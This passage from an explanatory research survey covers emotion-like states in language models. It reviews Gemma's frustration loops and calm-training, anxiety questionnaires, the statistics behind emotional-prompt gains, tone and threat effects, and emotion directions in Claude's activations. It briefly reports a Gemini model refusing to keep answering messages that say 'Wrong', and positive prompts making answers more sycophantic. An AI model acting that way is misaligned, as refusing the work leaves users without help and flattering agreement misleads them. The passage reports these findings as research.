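- When the researchers hid the model's own earlier replies, the average still rose to 3.4, but only about 14 percent of replies scored 5 or more by the fifth turn, compared with about 80 percent in the ordinary version.
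- When they put the whole history into one user message, distress was as high as in a normal conversation.

Much of the distress therefore came from a loop in which Gemma read its own frustrated replies and continued in the same tone. This resembles the effect of an anxious story, except that Gemma wrote the emotional text itself. The rest of the distress came from criticism alone, with no emotional text to imitate.

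The difference between model families seems to arise after the initial training on large amounts of text. Soligo and colleagues gave the base and assistant versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo the openings of replies and measured the frustration in their continuations. The base models, which had only the initial training, showed similar levels of frustration. Further training to make them useful assistants lowered it in Qwen and OLMo and raised it in Gemma. From a neutral opening, the Gemma assistant showed high frustration in 6 percent of continuations, its base model in 2 percent and the other two assistants in none.

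### Training Gemma to stay calm

Reassurance in the prompt helped only partly, much like the relaxation exercises. Telling Gemma that it was naturally calm and that puzzles can be tricky cut its average score from 4.3 to 2 in three-turn conversations, but 10.5 percent of replies still scored 5 or more.

Soligo and colleagues then trained Gemma on the calm replies. Training it only to imitate them failed and made its answers longer, which may have given it more room for emotional remarks. Direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of replies to the same prompt and makes the preferred reply more likely relative to the other, worked much better. After training on 280 pairs, all from number puzzles, the share of high-frustration replies fell from 35 percent to 0.3 percent across all the evaluations, including those with ordinary questions. Scores on mathematics, reasoning and emotional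 understanding did not fall. The trained model still recovered poorly when it had to continue an extremely frustrated reply, and 38 percent of its continuations scored 5 or more.

Training a model to sound calm might hide distress-like activity without removing it, so the researchers checked the activations in two ways. One was to limit the training to certain layers. Changing only the last 20 layers did not work well, while changing only layers 30 to 35 was nearly as effective as changing all of them. This suggests that the training did more than filter words at the output, since changing the late layers should have been enough for that.

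Second, they converted activations in the middle layers into scores for each word in the vocabulary, as the last layer normally does, and averaged the scores of words for anger, sadness and other emotions. They measured these averages in standard deviations from ordinary conversations. In one frustrated conversation, the original Gemma's anger score reached 0.6 by the end of the first turn. When the trained model processed the same text, neither its anger score nor its sadness score rose above 0.2. Over twelve such conversations, the original model's scores for negative emotions were elevated before the first emotional word appeared.

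Because both models processed identical text, the difference must come from the training. But the measure reflects how strongly the middle layers favor emotional words, and the training penalized replies full of such words. We would therefore expect a lower reading whether training removed a distress-like condition or just made the model less inclined, from an earlier layer on, to write about one. Soligo and colleagues acknowledge that hidden emotions are hard to detect because a reading can only be checked against the sentiment of the text. They also found that the models mostly criticized themselves and rarely changed what they did. The exceptions were refusals, as when a Gemini model said it would no longer respond to messages saying "Wrong".

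### Does a frightening text simply call for frightened answers?

According to the extrapolation explanation, anxious answers are just a likely continuation of an anxious text. Calmer answers after a relaxation exercise could have the same explanation, since published writing also describes how people feel after one. Schulz and Scheuber tested this explanation by showing the texts from the GPT-4 study to models from other developers and asking what a person would score after reading them. If general knowledge of human writing is enough to predict the study's result, then the result doesn't show whether the model was in an anxiety-like state or only continuing the text.

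The three models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, correctly predicted the direction and size of both the rise and the fall, though not the score for each passage. All three models' responses denied familiarity with the study, but this is weak evidence that it was absent from their training data, since such responses are often wrong. Schulz and Scheuber also repeated the original experiment on these models and GPT-4o, and scores rose after the trauma stories and fell after the relaxation exercises in all four.

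Two results did not match the forecasts. Scores fell after the vacuum cleaner manual in the original data, but not in the new runs. Relaxation lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's score by more than any forecast predicted, and this difference persisted across repeated runs. Schulz and Scheuber treat the relaxation result as a reason to examine that model's internals, not as evidence of an emotional state. A successful forecast does not rule out such a state either, because a model that had one would give the same answers.

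The relaxation effect is especially open to this objection. Schulz and Scheuber point to a 2026 study by Wekenborg and colleagues in which a mindfulness text lowered emotion ratings by more than half, even in models that had read nothing upsetting.

The rejection experiments are harder to explain this way, but the explanation could still apply, since stories about people who fail repeatedly also tend to end in frustration. Yet the same rejections had almost no effect on Qwen and Claude, so the likely continuation depends on how a developer has trained its assistant to respond as well as on the text.

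### Do the scores predict anything else?

Defenders of the questionnaires can accept all of this and still find the scores useful. A score that predicts what a model will do on another task carries information about the model, whether we call it anxiety or text continuation. The evidence that anxiety scores do this is thin, since the STICSA scores that Coda-Forno and colleagues collected were only weakly related to biased answers. Research on other questionnaires gives a better idea of when scores predict behavior.

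Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, asked eleven models about their intentions and attitudes toward a specific task, then gave them the task. Within one conversation, the models' answers and behavior had an average correlation of 0.40 for risk-taking, honesty and sycophancy (agreeing with others against the evidence), similar to the figure for people. Questions about broad personality traits did not predict behavior. The STAI-S is more like these broad questions than the task-specific ones, since it does not mention any task.

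The correlation of 0.40 may only reflect the model acting consistently with its earlier answers, which were still in its input when it started the task. When the questions and the task were in separate conversations, the correlation disappeared for sycophancy but remained for implicit bias, which the researchers attribute to training. Within a single conversation, models that expressed a stronger intention to avoid bias gave more stereotyped responses on the implicit bias task (r = −0.59).

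Other comparisons between questionnaire answers and behavior are less favorable. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote a questionnaire about habits typical of language models, such as unnecessary refusals. Its scores correlated at only 0.09 with human ratings of the models' behavior, so they explained less than 1 percent of the variation. In *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026), the largest gap between self-description and behavior was for rash action under negative emotion, with an average of 47.5 percentage points. Models often described themselves as more impulsive in this respect than their choices in concrete scenarios showed. An anxiety questionnaire would need to predict this kind of trait.

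A score can also predict a model's behavior without reflecting anything specific to that model. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' descriptions of themselves with their measured behavior and found a correlation of 0.24. Other models' descriptions of themselves predicted the same behavior better, with a correlation of 0.35. The descriptions seem to reflect how AI systems generally behave, and little about how each model differs from the others.

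### Comparing ratings with activations

Researchers can also compare a model's self-ratings with its activations. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) studied eight open models with up to 27 billion parameters in ten-turn conversations. They built activation directions for four states, such as happy versus sad, and asked the model to rate itself from 0 to 9 after each turn. They did not keep the questions and ratings in the conversation.

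The model's ratings were only very weakly related to the projections measured over its reply before the question. A projection one standard deviation higher went with a rating 0.02 to 0.11 standard deviations higher, depending on the state. When the projection was measured at the token where the model began its answer, the range was 0.09 to 0.33. The question moved the projection by about three standard deviations, and a question about the length of the last reply moved it just as far. A rating therefore mostly reflects the activations after the question, which may differ considerably from those that would have shaped the model's next action.

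However, steering along a direction changed the rating as expected in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state, by an average of 0.9 to 2.1 points depending on which of the four states was rated. Because the text stayed the same, this is evidence that the model doesn't base its answer on the conversation alone. But the rating was most closely related to the direction for its own state in only 9 of the 32 combinations, so a high rating for one feeling might reflect a different one.

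Open questions can fail to detect a change in a model's internal state. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) steered models toward a pain state and asked them about it while the steering was still on. At moderate steering strength, a Llama model answered that nothing had changed in 93.6 percent of its reports, and two Qwen models gave that answer in 78.1 and 100 percent of theirs. A low anxiety score is therefore poor evidence that an emotion direction is inactive.

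Researchers could build on the GPT-4 study to test the defenders' reply. The military story produced a score about 16 points higher than the accident story did. If the score carries useful information, the military story should also change behavior more on a task that neither story mentions. Across many stories, the model's own scores should also predict the size of the change better than another model's guesses about how upsetting each story is.

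## Emotional appeals and task scores

Task scores are a stricter test than anxiety questionnaires of whether emotional wording changes what a model does. Questionnaire answers may only reflect the tone of the preceding text, but the answer to an arithmetic problem is right or wrong whatever the tone. The claim that emotional wording raises task scores goes back to 2023, when Li and colleagues added short emotional appeals to ordinary prompts and reported gains of 8 percent on one set of tasks and 115 percent on another.

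### Eleven sentences and 45 tasks

Li and colleagues called their method EmotionPrompt and based its eleven sentences on three psychological theories. They drew the career sentence and "You'd better be sure" from self-monitoring theory, which concerns how people adjust their behavior to how others see them. They drew encouragements such as "Believe in your abilities and strive for excellence" from social cognitive theory, which links performance to belief in one's own ability. Questions such as "Are you sure?" are based on research on how people regulate emotion by reconsidering a problem.

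Some of the sentences contain little emotion. One is a request for a confidence score between 0 and 1. The longest combines requests for a confidence score and a brief explanation of the answer with a statement that the task is vital to the user's career. If that sentence improves task scores, the request for an explanation could be the reason.

Li and colleagues took 24 mostly simple tasks, such as making a word plural or adding two numbers, from the Instruction Induction collection and 21 harder ones, such as judging what caused an event, from BIG-Bench. They tested Flan-T5-Large, Vicuna, Llama 2, BLOOM, ChatGPT and GPT-4. They added the sentences to prompts written by people and to prompts written by a program called Automatic Prompt Engineer. On Instruction Induction they also tested prompts that included five worked examples. The scores below are averages over the six models.

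| Tasks and prompts | No added sentence | Average of the 11 sentences | Best sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction Induction, human-written | 51.65 | 51.98 | 55.24 |
| Instruction Induction, machine-written | 48.75 | 48.84 | 52.35 |
| Instruction Induction, human-written, with examples | 47.97 | 50.02 | 52.40 |
| Instruction Induction, machine-written, with examples | 46.68 | 48.41 | 50.62 |
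| BIG-Bench, human-written | 10.16 | 10.61 | 11.92 |
| BIG-Bench, machine-written | 2.39 | 5.20 | 7.47 |

Both headline figures come from the last column. The average relative gain from adding the best sentence is 8.00 percent across the four Instruction Induction rows and 115 percent across the two BIG-Bench rows. With the average sentence, the gains are 2.2 and 61 percent.

Adding an emotional sentence to a human-written prompt without examples raised the Instruction Induction score by only a third of a point on average. Scores rose in Vicuna, Llama 2 and ChatGPT but fell in Flan-T5-Large, BLOOM and GPT-4.

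### How five points become 115 percent

The BIG-Bench figure is so large mainly because of the way the benchmark is scored. Its scale sets random guessing at 0 and human experts at 100:

normalized score = 100 × (accuracy − chance) / (expert accuracy − chance)

Suppose a task has four answer options, so chance accuracy is 25 percent, and experts get 95 percent right. A normalized score of 2.39 then means an accuracy of 26.7 percent, and a score of 7.47 means 30.2 percent. Accuracy rises by 3.6 percentage points, a relative increase of 13 percent, while the normalized score rises by 213 percent because it started close to zero.

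The 115 percent figure is the average of this 213 percent gain with machine-written prompts and a 17 percent gain with human-written ones. The machine-written prompts did so badly on BIG-Bench that even with the best emotional sentence added, they scored below the human-written prompts without one. Someone who starts from a human-written prompt would gain 1.8 points on the 100-point scale.

A relative gain means little when a model's starting score is near zero. Llama 2 rose from 0.06 to 2.05 with human-written prompts, an increase of more than 3,000 percent, but was still barely better than guessing. With machine-written prompts it started at −0.16, so a percentage gain would not be meaningful.

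### The best of eleven useless sentences

Reporting the best sentence creates a further problem, because the best of several scores tends to be a lucky one. Suppose that none of eleven sentences has any effect, and that a researcher tests each on 1,000 questions that the model answers correctly 65 percent of the time. Chance alone gives the scores a standard deviation of

√(0.65 × 0.35 / 1,000) = 0.0151

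or 1.51 percentage points. The highest of eleven independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.59 standard deviations above the mean. The best sentence will therefore score about 1.59 × 1.51 = 2.4 points above 65 percent, although it does nothing.

This calculation assumes that the errors are independent, as if each sentence were tested on its own 1,000 questions. In practice researchers use the same questions for every sentence, which makes the figure smaller. An unusually hard set of questions lowers all eleven scores and the baseline together, so differences between sentences come only from questions that the model answers differently depending on the sentence.

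Suppose that the model gets 600 of the questions right and 300 wrong whichever sentence is added, and has an independent 50 percent chance of getting each of the other 100 right. Its expected accuracy is still 65 percent, but the standard deviation is now 5 questions, or 0.5 points. The best of eleven useless sentences then appears to raise accuracy by only 0.8 points.

Chance can also produce a larger apparent gain on small tasks. Most tasks in the EmotionPrompt study have about 100 test items. If the model is equally likely to get each of 10 items right or wrong, the standard deviation of the score is 1.6 points, and the best of eleven sentences appears to gain 2.5 points. If the researcher picks the best sentence separately for each task, averaging over 24 tasks does not remove this gain, because each task's best score includes it. Li and colleagues do not make clear whether their best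 results use one sentence per task or one per model. In the first row of the table, the best result is 3.3 points above the average, so chance could account for much of the difference.

Li and colleagues found that the career sentence did best on Instruction Induction but poorly on BIG-Bench, and concluded that different tasks need different appeals. That may be right, but the same pattern could appear if the sentence came first on Instruction Induction partly by luck. Choosing the best sentence on half the questions and scoring it on the other half would separate the two explanations.

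Selection does not affect the average column, however, so the gains of about 2 points there for prompts with examples need another explanation.

### Ratings and truthfulness

To test open-ended writing, Li and colleagues had GPT-4 answer 30 questions with and without an emotional sentence. A group of 106 people, mostly students, rated both answers from 1 to 5 for quality, truthfulness and responsibility. Ratings for the emotional version were 10.9 percent higher on average.

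The number of raters makes this result look firmer than it is, because they rated only one pair of answers per question. The ratings describe 60 particular texts, and GPT-4 would have written different ones on another run. The responsibility scale also gave high marks for constructive guidance and humanitarian concern, so an answer that picked up the warm tone of an encouraging prompt would score well on it even if it were no better in other ways. In one of the two cases where the emotional prompt did worse, its answer used "completely" and "will not" in place of cautious wording such as "generally".

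On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, the paper reports gains of 19 percent in truthfulness and 12 percent in informativeness for ChatGPT, Vicuna and Flan-T5-Large. These figures match the average gain in percentage points from each model's best sentence, chosen separately for truthfulness and informativeness, so the two gains may come from very different sentences. For example, the request for a confidence score gave ChatGPT its highest informativeness, 94 percent, but its lowest truthfulness, 61 percent.

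Across all eleven sentences, truthfulness rose by about 3 points on average and informativeness fell by about 5. Vicuna accounts for most of the fall. After "You'd better be sure", 99 percent of its answers counted as truthful and none as informative, as happens when a model gives only noncommittal answers.

### Insults and bad news

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *NegativePrompt*, reported that discouraging prompts also improved scores, by 12.89 percent on Instruction Induction and 46.25 percent on BIG-Bench. If encouragement improves scores because it is encouraging, these prompts should have lowered them. The study tested ten sentences, such as "Perhaps this task is just beyond your skill set" and "Everyone else managed to do it; why can't you?", on the same 45 tasks and five of the same six models, leaving out BLOOM.

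These figures also come from the best-performing sentence. With human-written prompts and no examples, the average discouraging sentence lowered the Instruction Induction score from 56.08 to 54.37. With examples, it raised the score from 59.47 to 64.15. This is a large increase, and selecting the best sentence cannot explain it because the figure is an average.

Encouraging and discouraging sentences both helped most when the prompt contained examples, which suggests that their emotional content did not cause the improvement. In those prompts, the added sentence comes between the instruction and the examples. An unemotional sentence in the same place might have helped as much, but neither study included one.

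The two papers also report different scores for the models with no added sentence. Llama 2's score on Instruction Induction with human-written prompts and examples is 5.08 in the EmotionPrompt paper and 59.39 in *NegativePrompt*. A difference in model version, prompt format or scoring must explain this 54-point gap, which is about five times Llama 2's gain from the best discouraging sentence in the same setting.

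Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, The Bad, and Why*, reported that emotional text can also lower a model's performance. Their EmotionAttack method puts a sentence such as "Your friend Bob is sick" or "Your most treasured possession has been stolen" before the instruction. These sentences lowered performance by 10.13 percent on language tasks and 12.30 percent on reasoning tasks, while encouraging sentences raised it by 13.88 and 11.76 percent.

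The harmful texts included a happy one, "A child is laughing joyfully, sum the two given numbers", and another that begins with the sun splitting in two. The texts have nothing to do with the task and run straight into the instruction, which could confuse a model whatever the mood. The researchers ranked seven of the texts by how emotionally arousing they were and found no clear relation to performance. They also decoded the average embedding of their prompts to look for an explanation inside a model, but the score changes alone give little reason to attribute the harm to emotion.

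### Six emotions on newer models

In a more careful test, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (*Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, April 2026) put a sentence of five to eight words before each question to express the user's happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust or surprise. A typical fearful sentence was "I'm seriously freaking out about this decision!" GPT-4o wrote the sentences under instructions not to alter any fact or number in the question, or its difficulty. The six benchmarks covered school mathematics, general reasoning, medicine, reading comprehension, common sense and social situations. Qwen3-14B, Llama 3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3.2 answered at temperature 0, so random sampling could not produce differences.

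Most changes in accuracy were close to zero. On the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, adding an emotional sentence changed all three models' scores by no more than half a point. A fourth model, GPT-OSS, lost up to 1.8 points on the same benchmark. Moving the sentence to the middle or end of the question made little difference. Rewording the question itself lowered accuracy much more, by 1.3 to 7.8 points.

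The spread was largest on SocialIQA, which asks about people's motives and reactions, but an emotion that helped one model could hurt another. Zhao and colleagues suggest that emotional context interacts with questions that are already about feelings and intentions. If a sentence expressing fear comes before a question about why somebody left a party, the model could also treat that sentence as part of the story, which would change the question as well as its tone.

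Two further checks used medical exam questions. Changing "I am afraid" to "I am extremely afraid" lowered accuracy slightly at most, with no steady trend across models and emotions. Emotional sentences written by four graduate students gave nearly the same accuracy as those written by GPT-4o. That comparison used one model and 219 questions, so it could have missed a difference of one or two percentage points, but GPT-4o's melodramatic style probably did not hide a large effect.

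The study shows that emotional expression alone has little effect on the accuracy of these models. This doesn't directly contradict the 2023 claim. Several of the EmotionPrompt sentences raise the stakes or ask the model to check its work, while the sentences in this study only express a feeling. The models are also newer.

However, emotional prompts may have effects that accuracy scores don't measure. Patel and Liang (2026), in *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity*, compared prompts expressing joy, encouragement, anger and insecurity, and found that the positive ones led to more accurate and less toxic answers but also to more sycophantic ones. If this result holds, encouraging a model may make it agree with the user more as well as answer more accurately, and a benchmark of exam questions would measure only the accuracy.

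### Choosing an emotion for each question

An average near zero can hide gains on some questions and losses on others. Zhao and colleagues tried to exploit this with EmotionRL, a small network that picks one of the six emotions for each question. It works in four steps:

1. For every question in a benchmark's training set, the language model answers six times, once after each emotional sentence. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0.
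2. These rewards become target weights, and emotions that led to a correct answer get a larger share.
3. The network receives a numerical summary of the question and learns to predict the weights. The language model itself does not change.
4. For a new question, the network picks the emotion with the highest predicted weight, and the language model answers once with that sentence in front.

The weight of each emotion is *e* raised to the power of its reward, divided by the sum of these values for all six emotions. The full formula also subtracts the average reward, but this cancels out. If only fear and anger lead to a correct answer, each gets *e* / (2*e* + 4), or 29 percent, and the other four get 11 percent each. If all six answers are right, or all six are wrong, every emotion gets 17 percent, so the question doesn't train the network to prefer any of them. Emotional sentences rarely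 change the result, so most training questions must be of this kind.

Zhao and colleagues evaluated EmotionRL on five benchmarks, leaving out the general reasoning benchmark because it has no standard training set. They report that EmotionRL matched or beat the average of the six fixed emotions on all five and gave more reliable gains over prompts with no emotion. The paper plots these gains without giving their values, so they are hard to compare with the differences elsewhere in the study, which are fractions of a point.

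EmotionRL avoids the best-of-eleven problem because it is trained on one set of questions and scored on another. But the average of six fixed emotions is easy to beat, particularly where that average is below the score with no emotion. A policy that always used the emotion that did best in training would probably beat it too, without adapting to the question. A network that chose among six unemotional sentences might also do as well as EmotionRL. Without these comparisons, the result shows that the choice of sentence can be learned to some extent, but not that answers to different questions improve with different emotions.

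### Threats, tips and politeness

Users also thank models, insult them, threaten them and offer them money, and researchers have tested whether such tactics help. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Science Report 1*, compared "Please answer the following question" with "I order you to answer the following question". They asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini 198 doctoral-level science questions, repeating each question 100 times with each wording.

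The share of questions that GPT-4o mini answered correctly in a majority of attempts was 6.6 percentage points higher with "Please" than with the other wording (p = .006). For GPT-4o, the share was 4.0 points lower with "Please", but this difference was not significant at the .05 level (p = .065). Under stricter standards requiring 90 or 100 correct attempts out of 100, the two wordings did not differ significantly in either model.

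On some individual questions, though, the wording made a large difference. On one question, GPT-4o's success rate was 61 percentage points higher with one wording than with the other, and on another it was 63 points lower. Differences this large over 100 attempts are not chance, even though Meincke and colleagues compared many questions. The effects mostly canceled out across questions.

*Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2025) tested GPT-4o on 50 multiple-choice questions and found an accuracy of 80.8 percent after very polite openings and 84.8 percent after very rude ones, such as "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?" The difference was statistically significant over ten runs, but it amounts to two questions out of 50. Repeating the runs shows how stable the model's performance is on those questions and gives little evidence about how tone would affect its accuracy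 on others.

In a larger study with the same main title, *Mind Your Tone* (2026), Dobariya and Kumar ran the 50 questions again. Accuracy was now 82.2 percent with the very polite openings and 82.6 percent with the very rude ones, a gap of 0.4 points, down from 4. They also tested 570 questions from 57 subjects, and added flattery and threats such as "If you don't get this question right, I will destroy you". The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

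| Model | No opening | Very polite | Very rude | Threat | Flattery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.3 | 81.0 | 81.2 | 79.3 | 80.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.4 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 90.7 | 89.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 70.9 | 72.6 | 67.0 | 64.2 | 60.5 |
| GPT-5-nano | 82.4 | 80.3 | 78.0 | 71.2 | 78.1 |

Threats raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score by 1.3 points and lowered the other three models' scores by 2 to 11 points. Flattery lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's score even more than threats did, so hostility alone cannot explain the losses. The effect of tone also depended on the questions, since very rude openings raised Flash Lite's score by 8 points on the 50-question set and lowered it by 4 on the 570-question set.

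Dobariya and Kumar suggest that hostile prompts divert the smaller models into checking for policy violations and make Gemini 2.5 Flash reason harder. They call this speculative, and the experiment doesn't test it. A simpler possibility is that some models answered threatening prompts with a refusal or a comment instead of a letter, which the scoring program would count as wrong.

Other studies of politeness also found small effects. In *Does Tone Change the Answer?*, Cai, Shen and colleagues (2025) reused the polite and rude openings on 1,446 questions in six subjects. For GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Scout, rudeness significantly lowered accuracy only in some humanities subjects, and the effect largely disappeared when they pooled the subjects. Tone hardly affected Gemini 2.0 Flash. In *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o scored 88.70 percent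 after polite prompts and 89.04 percent after rude ones. In the same study, GPT-5-nano used about 12 percent fewer tokens after rude prompts.

In *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (2024), overall accuracy across eleven tasks was 80 percent whether the prompt didn't mention a tip or offered $1, $10, $100 or $1,000. On one task, detecting toxic comments, accuracy rose from 82 percent to 91 percent with the $1,000 offer. But it also rose to 89 percent when the prompt said there would be no tip, so the promise of a reward explains little of the gain.

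Testing whether emotion directions carry the effect of a prompt requires a reliable change in behavior, and most emotional sentences barely change accuracy. The largest losses, those after threats and flattery, occurred in GPT-5-nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose activations outside researchers cannot read. Among the open models, social questions are more promising to study than arithmetic, and changes in individual answers are more informative than a total score in which they cancel out.

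## What emotion directions register when a model reads a prompt

An emotional sentence that leaves a test score unchanged may still change a model's activations. The emotion those activations reflect depends on where in the text a researcher measures them. Activations on an anxious story mostly reflect the feelings of the people in it, while activations just before the model's reply reflect its tone. The most detailed evidence comes from Sofroniew and colleagues, who computed directions for 171 emotion words in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and measured them at many points in many prompts.

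### From stories to directions

The list of emotion words includes "afraid", "alarmed", "worried" and "worthless". For each word, the model wrote 12 one-paragraph stories on each of 100 topics, such as a delayed flight or a neighbor who wants to install a fence, for a total of 1,200 stories per emotion and 205,200 overall. The model was told not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms, so it conveyed nervousness through actions such as drumming fingers or wiping palms on jeans. It was also asked to mix first-person and third-person narration.

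The researchers then ran the stories back through the model, recorded the residual stream at every layer, and turned the activations into directions in four steps:

1. Average the activations within each story from the 50th token onward, by which point the emotion should be apparent.
2. Average the results over all the stories for one emotion.
3. Subtract the average over all 171 emotions.
4. Remove the components along which activations vary most in emotionally neutral text.

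The first three steps are a difference of means. All emotions share the same 100 topics, so the topics cancel in step 3. Step 4 deals with some of what does not cancel. The model wrote neutral conversations about code, facts and everyday tasks, without so much as a "Great question!", and the researchers applied principal component analysis to their activations. This method finds the direction of greatest variation, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it, and so on. They kept enough of these components, *p*₁ to *p*ₖ, to cover half the variation, and subtracted each emotion direction's extent along them:

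*d*(clean) = *d* − (*d* · *p*₁) *p*₁ − … − (*d* · *p*ₖ) *p*ₖ

Each *p* has length 1. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the direction (2, 1) mixed anxiety in the first entry with grammatical person in the second. If neutral text varied mainly in grammatical person, *p* would be (0, 1), and step 4 would leave (2, 0), which reflects anxiety alone.

This step can remove only what varies in neutral text. Mentions of sweaty palms and racing hearts are common in stories about fear and absent from conversations about code, so the "afraid" direction may partly reflect these physical descriptions. Sofroniew's team checked that the directions respond most strongly to the parts of a story that express or imply the emotion, but they accept that some confounds probably remain.

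Most of their measurements come from a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. A "reading" is how strongly the activation at a given token points along one of these directions.

### Implied emotions and a change of dose

Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether the directions respond to situations as well as emotional words by writing twelve short user messages, each meant to evoke one emotion without naming it. In one, someone is breaking into the user's apartment and the user's phone is almost dead. In another, the user has been unemployed for 18 months and has just received an eviction notice. Readings at the colon after "Assistant" generally matched the intended emotion, such as "afraid" for the break-in and "desperate" for the eviction. The test illustrates what the directions respond to but does not measure their accuracy, because there is only one message per emotion and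 some messages come close to naming it ("I feel terrible" for guilt).

All twelve messages also raised the reading on the "loving" direction, although only one was about love. If the model was preparing a caring reply, that would explain the rise better than anything the users felt.

A stricter test changes only one number in the prompt. A user writes that they feel great, have taken some Tylenol and are free of pain, and asks for help getting more. The dose is either a safe 1,000 milligrams or a life-threatening 8,000. At the digit that changes, the early layers show no clear difference between the two versions. In the late layers, the "terrified" reading is higher for the larger dose, and the gap is widest at the colon after "Assistant". The user is equally cheerful in both versions, so the difference must come from combining the number with the drug.

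This result makes it harder to choose a neutral control text. If a dose mentioned in a cheerful message can raise activation along the "terrified" direction, a dry factual passage about a dangerous subject might do so too. Tone is an imperfect guide to whether a control text is neutral for a model, so experimenters need to measure the model's activations on it.

### The user's emotion and the emotion of the reply

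In many prompts the user's emotion and the tone of a good reply are similar, so it is hard to tell which one a reading reflects. Sofroniew and colleagues therefore wrote eight prompts in which the two should differ. In one, the user says that AI systems make them nervous. In another, the user has had sharp chest pains for weeks and is sure they are nothing to worry about. Readings at the punctuation mark that ends the user's message were almost unrelated to those at the colon after "Assistant" (r = 0.11). The reading for "loving" rose between the two points in all eight prompts, whatever emotion the user had expressed.

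They then let the model write 20 tokens of each reply and averaged the readings over those tokens. Readings at the colon had a correlation of 0.87 with the readings over the reply, which accounts for 76 percent of the variation. Readings at the end of the user's message had a correlation of 0.59, which accounts for 35 percent. The large change in the readings over the few tokens between the end of the message and the colon is more informative than the colon's higher correlation, since a reading taken one token before the reply should predict it better than an earlier one.

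The researchers probably calculated the three correlations over different sets of emotions or prompts. If all three described the same set of readings, values of 0.11 and 0.87 would limit the third to about 0.59, and it could get that high only if the other two readings almost completely determined the reply's reading. Because "loving" is high in every reply, part of the 0.87 may reflect what Claude's replies have in common rather than how they differ from prompt to prompt.

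The emotion readings at the colon also depend on how a developer trained the model. The researchers compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its base version and found that later training raised the readings there for "brooding", "reflective" and "gloomy" and lowered them for "playful", "enthusiastic" and "spiteful". The shifts were similar for neutral and emotionally charged questions (r = 0.90). The same anxious story could therefore produce different readings in two assistants with similar base models. That would fit what Soligo and colleagues found when they compared the base and assistant versions of Gemma and Qwen.

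### Separate directions for the two speakers

Stories have characters but usually no conversation partner, so directions computed from them cannot show how a model distinguishes between two speakers. Sofroniew and colleagues therefore had Claude write dialogues between a person and an AI assistant, each with a randomly assigned emotion, such as an excited person talking to a melancholy assistant. They then computed directions for each speaker's emotion, separately on the person's turns and on the assistant's turns.

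Cosine similarity measures how far two directions agree:

cosine similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ × ‖*b*‖)

The cosine similarity between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are orthogonal (at right angles). The direction for a frightened person on the person's turns was very similar to the direction for a frightened assistant on the assistant's turns. The model seems to use one set of directions for the emotion of whoever is speaking and a second, nearly orthogonal set for the emotion of whoever is not. Replacing the labels "Human" and "Assistant" with "Person 1" and "Person 2" produced the same pattern, so neither set is specific to the assistant. The story-based directions resemble those for the current speaker.

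Because the "other speaker is afraid" direction is orthogonal to the ordinary "afraid" direction, a model's activations during its reply can project strongly onto the first while their projection onto the second stays at zero. A researcher who measures only the ordinary direction would wrongly conclude that the model no longer represents the user's fear.

The directions for the other speaker's emotions also seem to contain part of the present speaker's reaction. The direction for an angry partner is closest to the present-speaker directions for "sorry", "guilty" and "docile", with similarities of 0.33 to 0.36. The direction for a frightened partner is closest to "valiant", at 0.27, but is also similar to "afraid", at 0.21. A frightened user may therefore make the reply slightly more fearful and also more protective. These similarities are between directions, not measurements from live conversations,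 and some of them could come from Claude's habits in writing the dialogues.

### The search for a lasting emotional state

Sofroniew and colleagues found that Claude's emotion readings mostly follow the current passage rather than carrying over from earlier text. In one test, a user says that their marriage has been either "really hard" or "really good" lately and then describes an anniversary party in identical words. In the early layers, the readings for the two versions differ at "hard" and "good" but hardly at all during the description of the party. In the late layers, a small difference in the "happy" reading persists throughout the shared text and becomes much larger at the colon after "Assistant", where the model has to set a tone for its reply.

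Emotion directions can also become active again when the emotion becomes relevant. The researchers wrote 16 passages in which two people feel different emotions and a later sentence mentions both people again. When a word such as "her" referred to one of them, the direction for that person's emotion became more active in the later layers, while the direction for the other person's emotion stayed low.

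They then looked for a different kind of direction that would represent a speaker's emotion at every token, even where the emotion wasn't relevant. Each new text began by describing how a character felt, and a classifier had to identify which of 15 emotions it was from the activations on the character's later words. Random guessing would be right 6.7 percent of the time.

| What the character does after the description | Classifier accuracy |
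|---|---|
| Expresses the emotion | 71% |
| Hides it behind a different emotion | 76% |
| Talks about a neutral topic | 39% |
| Writes a story about a different emotion | 76% |
| Discusses someone else's emotion | 83% |

Accuracy was by far the lowest on the neutral topic, which is the closest match to an anxiety experiment, where a frightening passage comes before an unrelated task. Even where accuracy was higher, the classifier had probably learned quirks of the generated texts. When the researchers applied its directions to ordinary documents, readings were very low, and even the passages with the highest readings had little emotional content. These results do not rule out a lasting state, because the model could represent one in a way that a linear classifier cannot detect.

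The researchers did find directions for emotions that the context implies but the speaker does not show, which they call emotion deflection directions. When users insulted Claude, it replied calmly, and the direction for deflected anger was active during the reply while the ordinary "angry" direction was not. The two directions have very low cosine similarity, so a hostile prompt may affect the activations even when the "angry" reading is low. The deflection directions were also active on some strongly positive prompts, and the researchers cannot explain why.

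### How an earlier story can reach a later answer

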